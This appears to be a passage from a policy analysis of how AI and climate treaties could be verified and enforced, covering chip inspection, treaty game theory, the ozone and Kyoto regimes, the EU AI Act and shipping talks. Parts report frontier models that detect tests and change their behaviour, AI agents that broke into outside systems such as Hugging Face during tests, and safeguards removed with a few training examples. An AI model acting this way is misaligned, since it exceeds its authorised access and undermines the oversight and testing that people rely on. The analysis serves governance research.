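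A legal right of access might not be enough to check frontier models. Rost argues that disclosure can solve the problem of secrecy in simpler systems. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is secret only because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. A frontier model, however, may detect a test and change its behaviour, as the UN's AI panel also reported. Rost contends that even full access to the model's weights and training logs does not solve this. He presents the wider pattern as a hypothesis, based on six cases that he rated alone.

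Testing can't easily show that a model is safe, even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If it acts dangerously with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean tests, testers can say with 95% confidence only that p is below that figure. After 3,000 clean tests, p could still be close to one in a thousand, which at a million uses a day would mean up to a thousand dangerous acts daily. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Outsiders first learned of the July 2026 break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, not from a safety test.

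Testers have a related difficulty in showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model helps them design a pathogen, they know that it can, but if it fails, a better prompt or an extra software tool might still bring the ability out.

### Why chips are easier to count

Computing hardware is physical, expensive and countable. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and engineers can count the calculations they perform. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, found that these properties have led many researchers to treat chips as AI's equivalent of fissile material. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *The Open-Weight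 Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Inspectors with access to both countries could therefore cover around nine-tenths of the total.

The EU AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But regulators rely on figures developers report, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. He rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms using published research, taking the more cautious view where researchers disagreed. The table sets out what a treaty body would need to know.

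| What inspectors must establish | Possible method | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Power use, physical inspection | Available now, though power use gives only a rough indication |
| Who owns each advanced chip | A registry that follows it from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Where the chip is | Timed signals between the chip and known servers | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions need research |
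| How much computing it has done | A meter built into the chip | Needs research |
| Whether a training run matches its description | Replaying parts of the training record | Needs research |
| Whether all governments approved a run | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Timed signals put an upper limit on a chip's distance from a server because nothing travels faster than light. If the chip responds within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

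Replaying a training record is harder. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. The developer, or software on the chip, would save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data used between them. An inspector could then repeat one stretch of training from an earlier copy and check whether the result matches the next copy. This might reveal trade or military secrets, so one proposal is to repeat the training on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. Hatz describes a similar obstacle in the history of nuclear safety, where cooperating on complex technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

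Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of registered chips had taken part in a forbidden run and kept an honest record of it, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. As in Iraq, however, sampling cannot find what a state has left off the register. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. That is few compared with the number in the largest data centres, but the figure covers only one network.

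The records must also survive attack by the governments that own the chips. Ansari thinks inspectors could settle for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since even a well-equipped state could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in that production run would then have it.

Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Inspectors could start visiting data centres sooner and confirm that the buildings and chips were there, but they would have no dependable way to tell what the chips had computed.

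Developers may also learn to do more outside large data centres. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, using computers on different continents connected by the ordinary internet, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. A chip meter would also not detect some dangerous changes, because they need hardly any computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

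### Access, independence and measurement

| | Paris transparency framework | IAEA safeguards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Reports and answers from governments; no surprise visits | Legal right to inspect declared material, wider under the Additional Protocol | Mostly by agreement with developers; some legal powers in the EU |
| Independence | Foreign experts review official figures; scientists measure the air separately | International inspectors take their own measurements and samples | Developers run many of the tests and decide what most outsiders see |
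| What outsiders can measure | World totals well; national totals less well, depending on the gas | Declared material well; hidden material only with access or a tip-off | Chips and power use roughly; dangerous capabilities and intentions poorly |

The Paris framework gives its reviewers weak powers, but outside scientists can sometimes catch a false figure without needing permission. Nuclear inspectors do need permission, but they know which material to look for and how much of it matters. AI institutes have no general right of access and no agreed measure of danger comparable to the inspectors' threshold of 8 kg of plutonium. A treaty could grant access fairly quickly if the United States and China wanted it to, but developing a measure depends on research that may not succeed.

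## What happens to those who break or refuse the rules

Detecting violations of a treaty achieves little if countries still benefit from breaking it. No authority above governments can punish them as courts fine or imprison people who break the law, so a treaty mostly depends on what its members are prepared to do to each other. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that, under this limit, environmental treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

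### Why a treaty among ten countries stops at four

Suppose ten equal countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1. If k countries cut, each of them has a net gain of k − 3.5, while each outsider gains k and pays nothing.

| Countries acting | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total for all ten |
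|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A coalition gains from acting only if it has at least four members. A coalition of four is stable because if one member leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing instead of 0.5. A coalition of five is not stable, because a member that leaves still benefits from the other four countries' cuts and raises its gain from 1.5 to 4. The ten countries therefore end up with a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65.

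Members of a full coalition of ten could threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone left. But the other nine would each lose 5.5 by carrying out that threat, so they would be tempted to keep cutting without the deserter, and the deserter knows this.

The model also implies that treaties without penalties come closest to full cooperation when there is little to gain from it. If the cut costs only 1.5, two countries are enough to make acting worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks to two and achieves a total of 17 out of a possible 85. If the cut costs 8.5, the stable coalition has nine members and achieves 13.5 out of a possible 15.

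Real treaties often have far more than four members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. Some of these treaties are large because they require little, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect, and others because their members found a way to put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage.

In the example, a country that leaves the full coalition saves 3.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own cut, so it gains 2.5. If the others impose a penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders, for instance by restricting trade, the country does better by staying. All ten countries then make their cuts, and none is penalized.

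### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, applied this idea to trade. Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make governments join.

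*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested the proposal in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. Small tariffs held together a large coalition that cut emissions deeply. But the tariff has to cost a country more than joining would, and the cost of joining rises with the carbon price. At $100 a ton, the highest price tested, even a 10% tariff left the club well short of full membership.

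Objections to the club concern its legality, retaliation, fairness and how to start it. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a member must generally give all other members the tariff treatment it gives its most favoured partner. The rules allow some exceptions for environmental measures, but a tariff on all of a country's goods, clean or dirty, would be hard to justify under them. Nordhaus accepted that governments would need to change trade law. Countries outside the club could retaliate with their own tariffs, which would make membership less attractive. And many poor countries that have emitted very little would have to choose between the expense of a carbon price and a penalty from countries that grew rich on fossil fuels.

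Starting the club may be the hardest part, because its power to punish depends on its size. Suppose that in the ten-country example each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on an outsider. A club of four can impose only 2, which is less than the 2.5 an outsider gains by staying out, so nobody joins. A club of six can impose 3, so the remaining four countries are better off joining. In reality, a club without the United States or China would have much less market access to withhold, and the United States is leaving even the treaties that impose no penalties. The G7 launched a Climate Club in December 2022, but it imposes no tariff on outsiders.

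### Kyoto's penalties and the Paris committee

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol punished members for breaking its rules. If its ten-member enforcement branch found that a country had exceeded its emissions limit, the country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next period's allowance for every tonne of excess. It also had to produce a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. Starting with Greece in 2008, the branch suspended several countries from carbon trading because of problems with their emissions reporting.

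A country could avoid these penalties by negotiating an easier limit for the next period to offset the deduction, by refusing to accept a new limit, or by leaving the protocol. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but they had risen instead, and the government estimated that buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, and the enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its target.

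Barrett (2000) points out that a state can choose whether to join a treaty and then whether to comply. The Kyoto Protocol penalised only non-compliance. "There were no penalties for dropping out", Nordhaus said in a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), a research institute in Austria. Only Canada formally withdrew, so he exaggerated in saying that countries dropped out one by one. But Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol and declined new limits, which had much the same effect on their obligations.

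The Paris Agreement dropped penalties. Article 15 set up a compliance committee of 12 experts that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. The committee can open a case on its own initiative if a government fails to submit a climate plan or a required transparency report. It can talk to the government, recommend help or an action plan, and publish a finding that the document is missing. It cannot judge whether a plan is ambitious enough or punish a government for missing its target.

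Giving up penalties may have been the price of wide membership, but it left the gain from free riding untouched.

### What the ozone treaty did differently

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made it costly for countries to stay out. Article 4 required members to stop trading the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with countries that had not joined, and later extended the ban to products containing them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out and kept making these goods would therefore lose much of its export market. The ban also reduced leakage, because a factory gained less by moving to a country outside the treaty.

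The protocol also gave poorer countries time and money to comply. Developing countries with low consumption got an extra ten years to meet the first limits, and in 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund to cover the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since approved several billion dollars for projects such as converting refrigerator factories. When Russia and several of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline for ending production, the other members offered help while restricting Russian exports of the chemicals. Production there later ended with foreign funding.

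Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the UN, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The trade ban explains only part of this success, because the underlying problem was also much easier. A small number of companies made the chemicals, and they found affordable substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting these chemicals would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. In the ten-country example, this corresponds to a cut that costs less than 1, which every country would make without a treaty. Poorer countries had less to gain relative to the cost, and the trade ban and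 the fund were probably the main reasons they joined.

### A charge at Europe's border

The closest thing to a climate club penalty today is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide released in making them. If making a tonne of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price were €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be €160. If the producer had already paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne at home, the charge would fall to €100. Importers pay only a small part of the charge at first, because European producers still receive many of their emission permits free. The full charge applies from 2034.

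The charge puts less pressure on a government to adopt a climate policy for its whole economy than Nordhaus's tariff would, because it depends on the emissions from a particular product. A country with no climate policy can avoid it by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. The charge also doesn't cover most of what an economy emits, such as the carbon dioxide from power stations that supply homes. It can still discourage European factories from moving abroad and protect them from dirtier competitors.

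A government that introduces its own carbon price can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU through its carbon border charge. Several of the EU's trading partners, including Türkiye and China, have been creating or extending carbon markets, but they had other reasons to do so, which makes the charge's effect hard to isolate. India has called the charge unfair to developing countries, and Russia challenged it at the WTO in 2025.

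### Threats against a shipping rule

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, governments came close to adopting a climate rule with built-in enforcement. The Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy a ship uses, tighten that limit over time, and charge ships that exceed it. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85% of shipping's emissions. Shipping accounts for nearly 3% of the world's emissions. Port authorities can inspect and detain foreign ships that break IMO rules, so a shipowner could not easily avoid the charge by registering a ship in a country that opposed it.

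In April 2025, 63 governments voted for the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) draft Net-Zero Framework. Before the final vote that October, the United States threatened countries that backed it with tariffs, port fees, sanctions and visa restrictions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Governments then voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so at least 14 of the 63 earlier supporters did not vote against the delay. The American threats were probably not the only cause. The IMO's secretariat suggested the adjournment, since the agency prefers to avoid narrow majorities, and states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn its decisions by objecting in writing.

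The extra year did not produce a deal. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework and let shipowners use any fuel, including conventional diesel, as the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) describes. A working group met in September, when observers thought at least two-thirds of governments favoured central pricing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Five more days of talks in late November failed to settle the emission limits or how to enforce them. The IMO then extended its ordinary committee meeting to 4 December, the day it had reserved for a possible vote.

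No vote took place that day. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had proposed letting shipowners invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying a charge, and that Tuvalu was considering taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), an environmental campaigner who followed the talks lists Argentina, Panama and Liberia among the other opponents. Panama and Liberia have two of the world's largest ship registries, which gives them unusual weight under the tonnage rule. The talks resume in April and October 2027. The rules would take effect 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), so they could not apply before August 2028.

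Economists designed the club penalty to penalize countries that stay out of a climate agreement, but here a powerful outsider threatened to penalize those that joined. Trade penalties work for whichever side has the larger market and is more willing to use it. This also casts doubt on the hope that majority voting would make the COPs effective. The IMO can decide by majority vote, yet the framework's supporters have not managed to use the majority they had.

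### The EU's powers over AI developers

The EU AI Act is the strongest law in force that deals specifically with catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A company must obey it to sell in the EU, so the law relies on the size of that market to secure compliance, much as a club relies on the benefits it reserves for members.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under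 the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the dangers the Commission has in mind. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by proposing another method.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then got two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties through its AI Office, which can take increasingly severe steps.

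| Power | What the Commission may do | Publicly known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | More than 30 requests |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, using technical access or source code, with independent experts if it wishes | No formal evaluation announced |
| Article 93 | Request safeguards, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
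| Article 101 | Fine a provider | None announced |

A provider can face a fine if it refuses access to a model or ignores a measure that the European Commission requests under Article 93. The Commission can also make a company's proposed safeguards binding, according to the official text on its *Article 93* page.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3%, or about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected to gain more than that from releasing a model early might accept the risk of a fine, especially if it doubted that the Commission would catch it.

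The fine is also small compared with the damage a catastrophe would cause. Suppose a company with €20 billion in turnover releases a model with a 1% chance of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the maximum fine under this provision is €600 million. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be alive to collect the fine. Orders that stop a release are therefore more useful against catastrophic risk than fines imposed afterwards.

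Such an order can only take a model off the European market. A company could still train the same model in California or Hangzhou, and a system that escaped from there could harm Europeans. American export-control orders have also delayed Europe's testing. According to the New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model.

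### The first cases under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not properly described their training data.

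That summer's break-ins soon became the harder test of the law. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and models from Anthropic and Google had also entered other organisations' systems. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

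Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these cases, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the view that the Act therefore does not cover the tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

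Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the law may cover even models a company never releases. This has some support in a 2024 explanation by the Commission, under which a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Models used purely inside a company are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The Commission's case would be strongest if a developer were already using the model in its everyday work, and weaker if the developer were only testing an agent in a supposedly sealed environment.

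The Commission may soon have to defend its reading. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article's unnamed sources suggested that it could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was studying the companies' answers.

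Even with a favourable interpretation, the AI Office would have about 125 staff to enforce the law against some of the world's richest companies. In an open letter supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, three civil-society groups urged the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so enforcement could also provoke the kind of retaliation that stalled the shipping rules.

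The EU has meanwhile amended the law to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for systems such as those that help employers choose staff were moved to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. The amendments also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delays don't weaken the duties on frontier models, but they suggest that the EU is willing to adjust the AI Act under pressure from industry.

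### What the UN Security Council could order

The UN Security Council can give orders to every government in the world. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once it finds a threat to international peace, it can require all members to impose sanctions, and it can authorise the use of force. It can also set general rules without waiting for each government to sign a treaty. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it ordered every state to pass laws barring terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

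In principle, the UN Security Council could use its powers to make governments register large data centres, stop a dangerous training run, or cut off chips to a state that refused inspection. It could also treat severe climate damage as a threat to peace. The UN Charter doesn't define such threats narrowly, and the Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in 2014.

A decision of this kind needs nine of the 15 members' votes, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it to protect themselves or their allies. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a mild draft resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict, though 12 members voted for it and 113 governments had sponsored it. The Council is even more limited on frontier AI, because the United States and China can each block any order against their own companies.

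The veto also weakens the International Court of Justice, which found in 2025 that states may owe compensation for climate damage. If a state ignores a binding judgment, the winning side can ask the Council to enforce it. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment that Nicaragua had won against it.

Governments have found one way around the veto. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return automatically after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, but had no veto over their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions that September. An AI agreement could copy the design, so that penalties followed a breach unless the Council voted to stop them. But the United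 States and China would first have to accept penalties that might apply to them. Governments would also have to enforce the penalties, and Russia and China rejected the return of the Iran sanctions as invalid.

### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

The most comprehensive evidence on treaties' effects comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, then combined results from the 82 it judged to be of higher quality.

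One study found that treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, war, the sea and security mostly did not. Of the features negotiators can choose, such as complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement, only enforcement showed potential to make the less successful treaties more effective. This is a concern for the Paris Agreement, which relies heavily on transparency.

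The findings don't prove that adding penalties to a treaty would make it work. Governments choose which treaties to join and which to equip with penalties, and they may accept enforcement mainly where they already want to cooperate, in which case the treaty would have done well without it. The 224 studies also cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist, probably weighted towards those with easily available data.

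Many studies compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which can hide the benefits of treaties on global risks. If a climate agreement makes solar panels cheaper everywhere, both groups cut their emissions, and the comparison may show no effect even though the treaty worked. The comparison could also miss a treaty that prevented a catastrophe, because members and non-members would both have survived. The synthesis therefore gives better evidence about treaties whose benefits go mainly to their members.

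This may also help explain why trade treaties do well. If one country breaks a trade agreement, its partner can raise tariffs on that country alone. But all countries share one atmosphere, so they cannot withhold a cooler climate only from a country that breaks a climate agreement. Nordhaus's club, the ozone treaty's trade ban and the EU's control of its market all deal with this by tying a shared benefit to something governments can withhold.

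Governments have more to withhold in AI than in climate policy, including advanced chips, cloud computing and access to the best models. But the American controls on chip exports apply to Chinese companies however carefully they build their models, so the controls give those companies no reason to be more careful. To turn the controls into a club penalty, the United States would have to offer China chips in return for accepting common rules and inspections. It would then be selling its main rival the hardware that the controls are meant to deny it.

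## Whether the prospect of catastrophe makes cooperation easier

The threat of catastrophe might supply the penalty that climate and AI agreements lack. If one country's failure to act would bring disaster on everyone, including itself, that country gains nothing by free riding. Barrett (2013) concludes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that fear of disaster can make a treaty self-enforcing if governments know where the danger begins, but usually not if they don't.

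### Known and unknown thresholds

In the earlier example, ten countries can each pay 3.5 for a cut worth 1 to every country. This time, a disaster also costs each of them X unless all ten cut. If the other nine cut, a country that joins them gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and one that holds back gets 9 − X. The tenth country therefore prefers to cut if X is more than 2.5, and, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Without the disaster, a treaty would need a penalty of the same size.

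If nobody else cuts emissions, however, a single country can't prevent the disaster and would waste its money trying, so every country doing nothing is also a stable outcome. Economists call this a coordination problem. Each country wants to do its part if the others do theirs, so it needs assurance more than the threat of punishment. Negotiators can give that assurance by agreeing on a plan.

Suppose instead that nobody knows how many cuts it takes to avoid the disaster, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. One country's cut now lowers the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. The country gains 1 + X/10 from a cut that costs it 3.5, so it cuts only if X is more than 25. If X is 10, the ten countries could prevent a combined loss of 100 by spending 35, yet each prefers not to cut. The more uncertain the number of cuts required, the larger X must be for a country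 to cut. If that number is equally likely to be any of the m highest values, X must be more than 2.5m.

In Barrett's own model, each further unit of emissions cut costs more than the last, which makes the effect of an uncertain threshold much stronger. In one example, 20 countries must together cut 600 units to avoid disaster. Avoiding it is in their joint interest if the disaster would cost each country at least 50, and they can coordinate on avoiding it if the disaster would cost each at least 421. If the threshold might lie anywhere between 590 and 610, the loss needed for joint interest rises only to 55, but the loss needed for coordination rises to 8,703. Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference as long as the average loss stays the same, because Barrett assumes that countries care only about averages.

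### Experiments with students

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put groups of six students in a similar position. Each student got €40 and in each of ten rounds could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If the group fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the experiment. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

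When the risk of loss was 10%, failing to cooperate made financial sense. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded, while a student in a group where nobody paid kept €36 on average. At 50%, both choices were worth €20. At 90%, paying nothing left a student with €4 on average, so the five groups that failed did badly even if their members cared only about their own money.

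Barrett thinks the students failed mainly because they could not communicate. He argues that a treaty would have solved their problem. If one student refused to join, the other five could commit to paying €84 between them and leave the sixth to find the remaining €36. After paying, the sixth would have €4, compared with €20 as a member. This works only if the five can commit to paying exactly €84.

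In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students communicated by proposing a group target and pledging individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

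Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. All ten avoided it when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. None did when the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Students facing the uncertain threshold proposed an average of 166 chips, against 152 among those who knew it, but bought 77, against 151. Of the students facing the uncertain threshold, 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

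The collapse occurs because an expensive chip costs €1 but returns only €0.20 to its buyer. Within the range from 100 to 200, each further chip lowers the probability of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays €0.05. For the group as a whole, the same chip is worth €2. Each chip reduces the risk by more if the range is narrower. By this reasoning, an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is no wider than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

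*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five versions of the game, each played by ten groups.

| Threshold, in chips | Worth of a further €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided all risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
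| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When the range was only five chips wider on each side, every group failed completely. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and are not a separate confirmation.

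### Later evidence, and what it says about states

Governments negotiate repeatedly and may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240.

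Some groups got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–156 left the chance unchanged at 38%. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, though with only ten groups in each version, this could be luck. Groups in this last version could have made themselves completely safe for $132, or $22 a player. Most contributed less, accepting a large risk to save each player a couple of dollars.

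Uncertainty did less damage here than in the one-round games, partly because the researchers started the range of possible targets at zero, so every dollar gave some protection. The students in the 2012 game got none until they reached 100 chips. But the Australian players also paid about 85% of the expected target, compared with about half for the students. Seeing each other's payments after every round may have helped.

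In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers play such a game and found that they mostly kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. The fishers make a living from a resource that can collapse, so they may be better judges of the problem than students. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though genuine free riders ignored it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's 90% version with unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60, and found that the players divided the effort unfairly.

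These experiments show that people respond to the incentives in Barrett's model, but they are weak evidence about how much uncertainty governments could tolerate. The student players risked a few tens of euros or dollars and learned the outcome the same day. A minister who ignores a climate threshold may leave office decades before the damage, so governments may be less careful than the players. But governments can also bargain for years and link climate policy to trade, which the players could not do. The players also knew the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that studies have found mixed results on whether groups do worse when the odds are also unknown.

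Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups facing an uncertain threshold did better than groups with no threshold. Fear of a tipping point may therefore be useful even when it doesn't produce enough cooperation to avoid one.

### Greenland's tipping point

A climate tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing even if the warming stops. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (2022) that the Greenland ice sheet would begin an irreversible collapse at about 1.5°C, but that the threshold could be anywhere from 0.8°C to 3°C. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, which is past the lower end of that range.

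Warming the world through the rest of the range, from 1.4°C to 3°C, would take about 3.6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85 years of emissions at the present rate. This is based on the IPCC's estimate that each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. If the threshold lies in this remaining range and every point in it is equally likely, a country responsible for 2% of emissions would lower the probability of collapse by only about one in 4,000 if it stopped emitting for a year. The ice would also take centuries or millennia to melt, so most of the loss would fall on people who have no vote today.

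The effect is larger for the biggest emitters. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that if avoiding a threshold required cuts by China and the United States, each would have reason to cut once it was confident that enough others would. But this too assumes they know roughly where the threshold is. The climate also has many tipping points at different temperatures, so the expected damage rises more smoothly and governments have no single threshold to coordinate on.

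Scientists may be able to narrow the range of possible thresholds. A system close to tipping often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and researchers look for this slowdown in climate records. But Barrett warns that the method can miss real thresholds and predict false ones. It also works only near the threshold, when the emissions cuts needed to avoid it may have become much more expensive or impossible.

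### The argument over extreme warming

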